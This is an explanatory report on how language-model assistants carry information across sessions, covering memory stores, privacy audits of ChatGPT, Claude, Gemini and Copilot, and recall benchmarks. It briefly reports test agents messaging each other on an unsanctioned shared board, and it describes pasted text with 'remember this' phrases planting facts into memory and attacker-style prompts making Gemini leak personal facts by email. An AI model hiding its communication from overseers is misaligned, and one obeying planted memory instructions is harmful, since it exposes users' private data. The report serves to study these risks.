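# Self-Improvement and Persistent Memory in Current Language Models: What the Evidence Shows

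## What a language model keeps when a session ends

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a continuation of it, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Afterwards, a company normally freezes the weights and runs the same copy for everyone, so conversations with users do not change them.

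Assistants built on language models bring up details that a user mentioned last month, coding agents keep notes on the projects they work on, and AI companies report that their models help to build the next ones. People call the first two persistent memory. Self-improvement is a stronger claim, that the system itself produced a lasting change that makes it perform better later. Both require something to be kept after the conversation it came from ends, and it can be kept in only a few places.

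### Weights, context window, memory store

A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code). During a session, the model works only from its weights and its context window, the text it can read at once when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The window holds the user's messages, the model's replies, any documents and images, the results of tools, and the developer's instructions. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. Accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens in the window grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

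The model itself keeps none of the conversation between messages. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which other software calls Claude is stateless, so the calling program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. In the guide's example, a greeting uses 12 input tokens, and a second request containing the greeting, the reply and a new question uses 30. A developer can also write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues from that invented history.

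OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies will store the transcript so that developers don't have to resend it. Anthropic's feature is still in beta, and its stored transcripts expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI keeps a response for 30 days by default, and keeps anything attached to a "conversation object" without that limit. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as new input.

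A memory store is text or records kept outside the model's weights that software feeds back into later sessions. It can be as simple as a text file. The store is part of the harness, meaning the prompts, memory files, tools and control code around the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic, instruction files and the agent's own notes are among the things loaded into that window before the user types anything. Stored text affects the model's output only once the harness puts it into the context window.

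The context lasts for a session at most, and a memory store lasts until the user, the agent or the company edits or deletes it. Weights last until the company replaces them, which it can do without changing the product's name. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, had launched a model version called Doubao-Seed-Evolving with a schedule of two to four times a month, presumably for updates. Someone who finds such a product better in June than in May may be using different weights, and the improvement need not have come from anything that person typed.

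### The update rule

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents that work through long series of tasks, cover all these cases with one formula. With the numbering of steps left out, it is:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the state kept outside them, such as memory files and saved procedures. The new experience, e, can be a conversation, an error message, a user's correction, or a batch of training examples. The update procedure, U, takes the old weights, the old state and the experience, and returns new weights θ′ and new state s′. U can be a training run on thousands of chips or a few lines of code that append a sentence to a file.

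Take a plain chatbot first. A user talks to it for an hour and closes the window. The hour of conversation is e, and the update procedure throws it away:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s)

The next session starts where the last one started. Now add a memory store. The user mentions being vegetarian, the harness writes that down, and the note goes into the context of later sessions:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

When a saved note changes a model's replies, the weights stay the same, and the replies differ because the note is now part of the input. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour, and copying it into another account that runs the same model produces the new behaviour there too.

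For a retrained model, e is a set of training examples and U is fine-tuning, further training that changes an existing model's weights:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s)

Everyone who uses the new weights gets the change, including people who contributed nothing to it, and a bad change can't be undone by deleting a line of text. A system can also alter θ and s together.

Companies normally run these models without changing their weights during use, but researchers have built exceptions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines test-time training as updating the weights during deployment in response to the current query or session. The survey orders the changes a system can make while in use by how long they last. A revised answer is gone when the episode ends, a test-time update persists for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

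Older research on continual learning, or learning new tasks over time without losing earlier abilities, had little need for such an ordering. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this research mostly assumed a model acquires its abilities in training before release and carries them in its weights. Memory files depart from that assumption by storing information outside the weights, and test-time training does so by updating the weights during use.

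The contents of s depend on how often the rule updates it. Zhao and colleagues also write a version that updates after every action, where s includes the current context. Under that version, even the plain chatbot has a state that changes with each message, but it loses that state when the session closes.

### In-context learning

Within a session, a model can adapt to examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Zhao and colleagues date its broad demonstration to 2020, when research showed that a pretrained large language model could pick up many tasks from a few demonstrations in its context. Suppose a prompt lists three of a company's product codes, each with the department that handles it, and then a fourth code alone. If the codes follow a pattern, the model will often supply the right department, even though nobody trained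 it on this company's codes. The examples affect its answer because the network calculates each token from all the text in its context window.

To a user, a correction kept in the transcript is hard to tell from lasting learning. Suppose a coding assistant writes a function that saves appointments in the server's local time, and the user objects that the project keeps all times in UTC, the international reference time. The assistant fixes the function and uses UTC for the rest of the afternoon, even in code the user never mentioned. It does so because the correction is still in the transcript, which the harness gives the model again before each reply.

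Without a memory store, a correction made in one session is missing from the next, and the mistake can return. It can also return within the same session. When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software may replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that instructions given only in conversation can be lost at that point.

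### Four claims about one correction

"The assistant learned from my correction" could mean that it retains the fact, uses the fact, has got better at a task, or has got better at improving itself. Research terms don't help much in separating these meanings, and Chen, Wang and Qu complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" blur very different ambitions. The UTC correction can illustrate the differences between the four meanings.

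It is easiest to check whether the assistant retains the fact. Claude Code has a category of notes for users' corrections, saved as plain text in a file the user can open. The model's weights could retain the fact only if a later training run included the conversation, and OpenAI, for one, states that it does not train on data sent through its API without explicit consent. The repaired function also stays in the project, so an agent that opens that file next week may copy the UTC convention from it and appear to remember the correction, even if it has no memory of the session.

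A model can save a fact and still not use it. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes index, whichever comes first, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. A correction past the cut-off, or in a note the model never opens, has no effect. Even when a correction is loaded, the model may not follow it. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats such files as context, that strict compliance is not guaranteed, and that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. To test whether a note has an effect, one could start two new sessions, one with the note and one without, keep the repaired function out of sight in both, and ask for code that stores a time. If both sessions use UTC, the note made no visible difference, and the model may well have learned to use UTC in training because it is a common convention.

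Getting better at the task requires more than writing a single correct function. The assistant would have to make fewer mistakes when handling times in new work, including recurring meetings, daylight saving, and exports to someone else's calendar. It would also have to avoid new mistakes caused by applying the note too broadly, such as converting a shop's opening hours to UTC when they should stay in local time.

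In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of how researchers test self-improving systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out that retaining state does not establish that the state improves later performance. In one robotics study they cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were meant for. A note that reads well, and that the assistant itself judged worth saving, could likewise fail to improve later performance.

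The fourth claim requires a different kind of change. Suppose that after the UTC episode the assistant also revises its instructions for taking notes, so that every future note records the cause of the mistake, the cases where the rule applies, and a test that would catch a repeat. If the new notes prevent more errors than old-style notes would have, on corrections unrelated to time, the assistant has improved the way it improves. In the update rule, part of s′ now belongs to the update procedure, so the next update uses a different U. Zhao and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement this way.

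*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 paper on machines that act in the physical world, sets an even stricter standard with three separate conditions: the system acts better, its new procedure teaches better, and the improved improver can go on to improve itself. An assistant that only has permission to edit its note-taking instructions has not yet met any of them. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng put it, an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one, and finding out requires comparing the old and new note-taking from the same start with the same budget.

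### Where the ideas come from

The oldest and most ambitious of the four claims dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors, which could do the same in turn. He called this process an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as a feedback process in technology, which could run through a research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers just as well as through a single program rewriting itself. On that reading, the argument depends on whether the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A growing share of research done by AI does not by itself show that the gains build up in this way.

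In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility (roughly, its average success by a measure fixed in advance). Today's agents that edit their own code rely on tests and feedback instead of proofs.

The third idea is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference", though "catastrophic forgetting" is now the more common name. It happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can disrupt what the network needs for an old one.

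Language models have the same problem. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on models of one to seven billion weights in which successive rounds of fine-tuning weakened domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with larger losses in the larger models. Later work found that part of the measured loss was recoverable because the underlying knowledge was still there. A line about UTC in a memory file cannot cause this kind of loss, because it leaves θ unchanged. It does take up room in the context window, and Anthropic advises Claude Code users to keep each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably.

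## How deployed assistants carry information from one session to the next

Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian while asking a chatbot to plan a week of lunches on Monday, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks where to eat that evening. Unless the model's weights have changed in between, the chatbot can take the user's diet into account only if software saves that fact, keeps it, retrieves it on Thursday and places it in the context window with the new question. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for studying agents that learn from experience, treats preserving a fact, having access to it, using it and getting a different result as separate hurdles.

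### Writing the fact down

OpenAI has built two ways to carry information between sessions into ChatGPT. The older one, saved memories, came out in April 2024. During a conversation, the model calls a tool (software it can trigger with a specially formatted message) and passes it a short sentence to save, such as "User is vegetarian". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced these calls in the files that users can export from their accounts, where the tool is named "bio". In conversations with at least one such call, about one user message in eleven led to a memory update.

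The newer method saves information without needing a cue during the conversation. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that reads a user's chats and summarizes what seems relevant for later ones. This is a form of consolidation, the reworking of stored records between sessions. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 as a supplement to saved memories, then rebuilt it in 2026 as the basis of the memory system. The rebuilt version went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI said that a roughly fivefold cut in the computing required would allow it to extend the system to free accounts.

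Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from periodic summaries to saving information during a chat. Claude's earlier memory, which Syracuse University says reached all users in March 2026, combined a user's chats into a summary that it updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* now describes a set of topics that Claude saves during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date. Users can also prompt Claude to save something by saying "remember this", but Claude doesn't need the phrase.

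Whether Claude remembers that a user is vegetarian may depend on the user's reason. By default, Claude does not store health, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects, but users can turn on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will then remember. Vegetarianism presumably counts as an ordinary preference unless the user explains it by an illness or a faith. Even with the setting on, Claude won't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

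Gemini, Google's assistant, also offers personalisation from past chats. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, describe Google's memory as tied to its other services, so a health question in a chat may interact with the user's email, calendar or stored documents. Most of the detailed evidence about what Gemini keeps comes from outside testers, whose results appear below.

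### From the store to Thursday's prompt

A detail about the user, such as a diet, may be stored in several places at once. OpenAI's main help page on the subject, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which the user writes to apply to every chat. Claude stores memories in short text files, one per topic, that the user can open and edit. Each Claude project has a separate memory. Outside projects, ordinary chats share one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud, but not when it runs on the user's own computer.

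An assistant can't put all of this into every prompt, so it needs a way to select what to include. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer, but it doesn't publish how ChatGPT decides this. Claude's search of past chats, a feature for paying users, is easier to observe because it appears in the chat as a tool call. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches matching passages and adds them to the context window.

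As a memory store grows, an old entry may rank so low in the search results that it never reaches the model, even though it is still stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. OpenAI's advice allows for something similar. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, OpenAI says that if a user once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask about lunch. For anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, OpenAI recommends a saved memory.

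If the user's remembered diet reaches the model, the model can suggest a restaurant with vegetarian dishes. It can also use the diet in ways the user doesn't see. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better web search, for example by narrowing a restaurant search by diet. A list of sources may appear below the reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

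The controls differ in ways that are easy to miss:

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Switching memory off | Past chats stay. Switching it on again can create memories from them. | "Pause" keeps old memories unused, and chats held during the pause never enter memory. "Reset" erases everything. |
| Deleting Monday's chat | A separate saved memory of the diet can survive. | Memories made from the chat survive. |
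| Using a temporary or incognito chat | Creates no memories, but can read existing ones if the user allows it. | Adds nothing to memory or to the user's chat history. |
| Removing one fact | "Don't mention this again" makes references rarer and leaves the source in place. | The user can edit or delete the topic. |

Completely removing a detail such as a user's diet from ChatGPT can require deleting it from the memory summary, saved memories, chats, library files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Claude's older daily summary dropped anything that came from a deleted chat, but users can no longer rely on that rule.

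### What the companies disclose about weights

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe memory as summaries, saved items and searches, and neither describes giving individual users their own model weights. Separately, OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it excludes data from business, education and healthcare workspaces.

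Much of how these memory systems work is private. OpenAI's announcement of dreaming doesn't give the instructions for what the summary keeps, how often the process runs, or the text that ends up in the prompt. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, also notes that companies build memory in different ways and don't publish the details. A correct restaurant suggestion on Thursday therefore doesn't show whether the assistant got the diet from a saved sentence, the summary or a search of Monday's chat.

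### Long windows, compaction and caches

Other features can look like memory without carrying the user's diet from Monday's chat into a new one on Thursday. A long context window lets the model read more of the current session, but Thursday's window contains nothing from Monday. Reopening Monday's chat, or continuing a conversation stored on a company's servers, only gives the model the old transcript again. A stored chat works as memory for other sessions only once software can search or summarise it from those sessions.

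Compaction summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation within a single session. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes this step as irreversible and often lossy. If a user says at the start of a long planning session that they don't eat meat, and the summary keeps only the menus, the model may later suggest chicken because the restriction is no longer in its input. Consolidation also condenses text, but for use in later sessions.

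Prompt caching saves computation. As a model processes a prompt, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers for each token. A provider can store these numbers, known as the key-value cache, and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The new request must still contain that text, so the cache makes the answer faster and cheaper but gives the model no extra information. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that such states belong to one particular model and are hard to inspect or edit. Saving them to disk doesn't make them readable to a person or a different model.

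Agents can also store information in places that nobody designed as memory. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI test agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board.

### What ChatGPT saved, and whether users had asked

Two audits examined memories that ChatGPT users had donated. Dash and colleagues worked with 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained copies of their data under EU data protection law. Sixty-five of them had memories, 2,050 in total. Zaman and Hoque studied 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using data collected in February 2026.

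Only 4% of the memories in the first sample and 4.64% in the second followed a user's request. Both teams searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" and "store", and Zaman and Hoque also searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. These searches would probably have counted a memory prompted by a standing instruction like "from now on, answer in French" as unrequested, but only a great many such cases would reverse the result.

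It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its word. The company has defined saved memories as details users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and its dreaming announcement says the old system relied on strong cues. But its help page at the time of the first audit also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request. Dash and colleagues therefore consider the practice consistent with the written policy, but they point to a gap between the emphasis on user control and how the feature worked. Zaman and Hoque are more critical, saying the automatic writes bypass the user's choice.

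OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT not to proactively save sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of memories, and data that the law specially protects, such as health data, in 7%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its agreement with human annotators averaged 74% on a sample of 100.

Zaman and Hoque's finding that 41% of memories contained health disclosures needs more caution. About 62% of those disclosures were classed as age, gender or occupation given as context for a health question. The same classifier also gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health data. By that score, only 18% of memories would contain health disclosures. Even fewer were clearly sensitive. Of 7,051 entries, 135 concerned stigmatised conditions, a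 category that includes mental illness and substance use, and 125 concerned symptoms or physical states. These shares are small, but a single line about addiction treatment can do a person a lot of harm.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had typed. They measured how many of a memory's words appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, so the figure can be high even when the meaning is wrong. The overlap was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have been correct, because ChatGPT could read uploaded files that GPT-4o never saw. The test also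 doesn't detect memories that faithfully repeat something untrue in the history.

### Stored facts that the user can't see

Donated files show only what the company exports. Jarin and colleagues instead planted the facts themselves. In June and July 2026 they opened accounts for two invented users with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. Each user had about 83 personal facts, with values unusual enough that an assistant would be unlikely to answer correctly from general knowledge. The invented users disclosed these facts during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

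The auditors then deleted the chats but left the separate memory in place. They looked for the facts by opening the memory settings, asking a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each fact specifically. A fact counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it. The table leaves out Replika and gives percentages of the 83 facts.

| Assistant | Stored, by any method | Visible in settings | Given in reply to a general question |
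|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% |

A user who checked the settings page or asked ChatGPT what it remembered would have missed much of what it could still produce. OpenAI itself says that the memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details. Stored facts were also not reliably available. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT about individual facts, it gave the right value in 35% of its responses, below the 80.7% that counted as stored. In one case, Copilot said it did not have the user's birth date when asked directly, then disclosed it when the prompt was worded differently.

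These numbers come from a period when the products were changing. The auditors used free ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI was extending dreaming to free users at the time. Anthropic announced Claude's new topic files in August, after the tests, so the Claude results probably describe the older daily summary. Meta AI and Perplexity, which the auditors had also planned to include, dropped long-term memory during the study.

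Repeating the donated-data audits on the new ChatGPT would be difficult. According to Zaman and Hoque, the default version as of September 2026 shows a summary instead of individual entries, and the export no longer seems to contain memory entries.

### Stale, wrong and misplaced facts

A saved memory can become false when the user's circumstances change. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for dinner recommendations while in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for takeaway that is still open. The assistant relies on the old note and lists places open in Singapore at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. The technology site Thurrott quoted OpenAI as saying that saved memories could also contradict one another. Dreaming is supposed to fix this by updating memories, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI reports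 a substantial gain on its own tests of time-sensitive questions. A trip has an end date that software can use, but rereading old chats won't reveal an unscheduled change that the user never mentions, such as starting to eat fish.

Other memories are wrong from the start. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Similarly, if a host asks for vegetarian recipes before a dinner party, the assistant could record a guest's diet as the host's. Zaman and Hoque describe a related problem, in which the assistant records a passing complaint as a lasting trait, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples with the personal details replaced, but don't report how often this happens.

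An assistant can also disclose a correctly remembered fact in the wrong place. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to an outside address and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email without having come up in that session. Leaks occurred in 31.9% of responses. Across the test, Gemini disclosed 59 different facts, including a home address, an immigration status and details of a miscarriage. The prompts simulated ones that an attacker might plant or a user might send by mistake, so the rate does not estimate how often leaks occur in everyday email. They ran this test only on Gemini because the other assistants did not send email on their own during the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer separate memories for each project, which limit which chats can draw on a fact but don't stop an assistant from including it in an email written within the project.

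Assistants can also store facts from text that a user pastes in. In a second set of accounts, invented users who did not want anything saved pasted in an email or document and asked for a routine task such as a summary. The text contained their personal facts along with phrases such as "remember this". The share of facts stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% in Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% in Claude, from 33.7% to 44.6% in Gemini and from 80.7% to 84.3% in ChatGPT. Claude had stored no identifiers in the first set of accounts but stored half of them in the second, including phone numbers and legal names. The phrases may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted text also put into one message the facts that the first users had spread over 10 to 14 turns. The facts in this test were true and harmless to the assistant, but the auditors warn that an attacker could use the same method to plant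 malicious content, which would then be in the context of later sessions.

Assistants can sometimes disclose facts about a user even after the memory of them has been deleted. Jarin and colleagues removed both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again. In the accounts without pasted text, ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of responses, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4% and Claude in 0.6%. Gemini gave none, although it disclosed a few facts when the auditors used more manipulative prompts. Some of this may be delay, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems and allows up to 30 days to remove what it has derived from past chats when a user turns that feature off. Lucky guesses may explain some correct answers about relationship status or drinking, where there are few possibilities, but they are unlikely to explain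 how ChatGPT recalled a user's ulcerative colitis. Deleting the memory barely changed Copilot's rate in the accounts without pasted text, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but in the accounts with pasted text the rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Each figure comes from only two invented users, so it is hard to know which result a real user should expect.

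## Tests of recall across sessions

Researchers mostly compare memory systems using recall benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated conversations with questions and an answer key. Anyone can run a new system on these benchmarks, whereas an audit of a commercial assistant is hard to repeat because the company can change the product at any time.

### How researchers build one

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, a widely used benchmark for chat assistants, define each test item as four things:

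(S, q, t_q, a)

S is a series of dated chats between a user and an assistant, q is a question, t_q is the date the user asks it, and a is the right answer or a description of a good one. The question always comes after the last chat. The system receives the chats one at a time, saves what it is built to save, and then has to answer the question.

Wu and colleagues based the questions on 164 attributes of a person, such as belongings and life events. A language model wrote background stories around the attributes and proposed questions, which human experts filtered and rewrote. The experts broke each answer into the statements that support it. A language model then wrote both sides of a conversation that included each statement but was about something else. For example, a user asks for help with insurance and mentions in passing that they have just bought a car. After people had checked and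 edited these chats, software scattered them among unrelated ones. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

The benchmark covers five abilities, which an invented user's chats can illustrate:

| Ability | Earlier chats | Later question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The user mentions being vegetarian. | "What diet do I follow?" | Vegetarian |
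| Combining sessions | One chat mentions a Thai cooking class, another a bread course. | "How many cooking courses have I taken?" | Two |
| Time order | The user gets an oven on 3 March and a pasta machine on 20 March. | "Which did I get first?" | The oven |
| Updated fact | The user later starts eating fish. | "Do I eat fish?" | Yes |
| Declining to answer | The user never mentions an allergy. | "Which nuts am I allergic to?" | The user never said |

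Thirty of LongMemEval's 500 questions contain a false premise so that a system that always guesses will lose points.

The last component is the scorer. Older tests often use F1, which measures the overlap between the words in an answer and those in the answer key. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the key is "vegetarian" and the assistant replies "You told me you're vegetarian." One of the reply's five words matches, so P is 0.2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.33, although the reply is correct. LongMemEval instead uses GPT-4o to judge whether the answer is right, and its verdicts matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

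### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and their first scores

The other common starting point is LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between pairs of invented people, described by Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each speaker a personality and a timeline of up to 25 events spread over 6 to 12 months. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogue, and human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns to remove inconsistencies. Some test questions require general knowledge as well as information from the conversation. Others are "adversarial", meaning that they invite a wrong answer when the right response is that the conversation doesn't contain the information.

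People had an F1 score of 87.9, and GPT-4-turbo scored 32.4. Part of that gap arose because the model's 4,000-token window couldn't hold the average conversation, which was 9,000 tokens long. A version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window did better overall but scored only 2.1 on the adversarial questions, where GPT-4-turbo scored 70.2. The longer input gave GPT-3.5 more material for false answers, and it often attributed events to the wrong speaker.

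For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues also tested two products by hand in August 2024. Annotators held three to six chats with ChatGPT and with Coze, another assistant with memory, then opened a new session and asked one of 97 questions. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when the same model was given the full text of the chats. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on, while Coze often failed to record facts the user had mentioned indirectly.

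These results describe products and models that are now two years old. Researchers still use both benchmarks, and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) reports results on LoCoMo. But newer LoCoMo scores often come from a smaller set of questions and a different scorer, so they can't be read as progress from 32.4 towards 87.9. Newer benchmarks with longer histories give a better idea of what remains difficult. In 2026 results, the best system on LongMemEval-V2 answers 70 to 75% of questions correctly, and the best on Memora scores about 41 out of 100 for remembering facts over three months.

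### Longer histories

BEAM (2025) has 2,000 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with histories from 124,000 to 10 million tokens. The longest histories are ten times what a model with a one-million-token window can read at once. MemoryAgentBench (2025) has 2,071 questions about histories from mixed sources, averaging 285,000 tokens. It tests agents on retrieval, on learning during use and on forgetting.

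Those sizes come from a comparison in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Despite its name, this benchmark tests a different kind of memory from the 2024 one. Its histories are records of agents working on websites, including an online shop, a forum and a business system called ServiceNow. The smaller version has 100 records and about 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 records and 115 million tokens. The 451 questions ask about page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps in a task and recurring problems. Some questions contain a false assumption about the site, which the system has to notice.

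In this test, a memory system reads the records, receives a question, and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. A small model called Qwen3.5-9B, the reader, then answers the question. The reader is the same for every memory system, so a stronger reader can't make up for a weak memory system. Without any evidence, the reader answers 1.3% of the questions correctly.

| Method | 25M tokens | 115M tokens | Time per question |
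|---|---|---|---|
| Search for matching excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| The same, plus notes on each record | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-R, which searches excerpts, events and notes separately | 58.6% | 57.0% | about 26 seconds |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | about 3 minutes |
| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with added instructions and tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | about 2 minutes |

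Wu and colleagues conclude that coding agents make strong memory controllers, but some of the agents' lead may come from using a better model. The coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, while AgentRunbook-R used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to decide what to search for. Codex and AgentRunbook-C both used GPT-5.4-mini, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the added instructions and tools, which gained 5 points on the smaller version and 1.4 on the larger.

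### Memora and facts that expire

Most of these questions are about facts that stay true after they are stored. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that 94% of questions in LoCoMo and 85% in LongMemEval could be answered using no more than two earlier sessions. LongMemEval includes facts that are updated, but they change at most twice before the question.

The Memora benchmark simulates ten people with different professions over periods of one week, one month and three months. Each person has preferences, activities such as spending and to-do lists, and goals such as a food budget. A simulator sets when each fact appears, changes or lapses, and records the full state after every session. Over three months, a person has an average of 1,991 sessions containing 1,171 changes to memory, of which 63% are additions, 18% updates and 19% deletions. Many other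 sessions are small talk. The average question for the three-month period requires evidence from 28 sessions and involves about 15 updates or deletions.

The 600 questions fall into three tasks. Uddin and colleagues illustrate the reasoning task with a user who sets a weekly grocery budget of $100, reports spending $45.50 and then $30.25, and asks whether they are still within budget. The right answer is yes, with $24.25 left. In the recommending task, a user who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films and now enjoys comedies asks for a film, and another Nolan thriller would be a poor suggestion.

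The remembering task includes requests such as reading out a to-do list. One simulated researcher adds three items in separate chats: planning a trip to a conference, visiting the library and preparing lecture materials. She later reports that the library visit is done and, in another chat, that the conference trip is planned. When she asks for her list, only the lecture materials should be on it. The scorer checks that the answer mentions the lecture materials and neither of the finished tasks.

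Memora combines the two kinds of check into one score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated, so the penalty is larger for a question with many outdated facts. For the to-do list, λ is 2/3. An answer with only the lecture materials scores 1. An answer with all three items scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, although it would get full marks on ordinary recall. An empty list scores 0.

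Three language models judge each check and the majority decides. On a sample of 100 decisions, they agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. The judges had split on half of those decisions, and agreement was lower there, so agreement across the whole benchmark is probably higher. A more awkward problem is that a helpful reply such as "you've already been to the library" could lose marks, because the checks test whether an answer mentions a finished task.

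The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, for one week and three months. The first three systems are language models with the conversation history in their context windows and no extra reasoning steps. The last four use separate memory stores.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 → 21.3 | 43.6 → 44.0 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
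| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 → 17.3 | 45.1 → 52.6 | 6.7 → 4.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 → 15.2 | 68.9 → 45.6 | 18.0 → 1.0 |
| Nemori | 65.1 → 33.8 | 52.8 → 41.7 | 18.7 → 6.5 |

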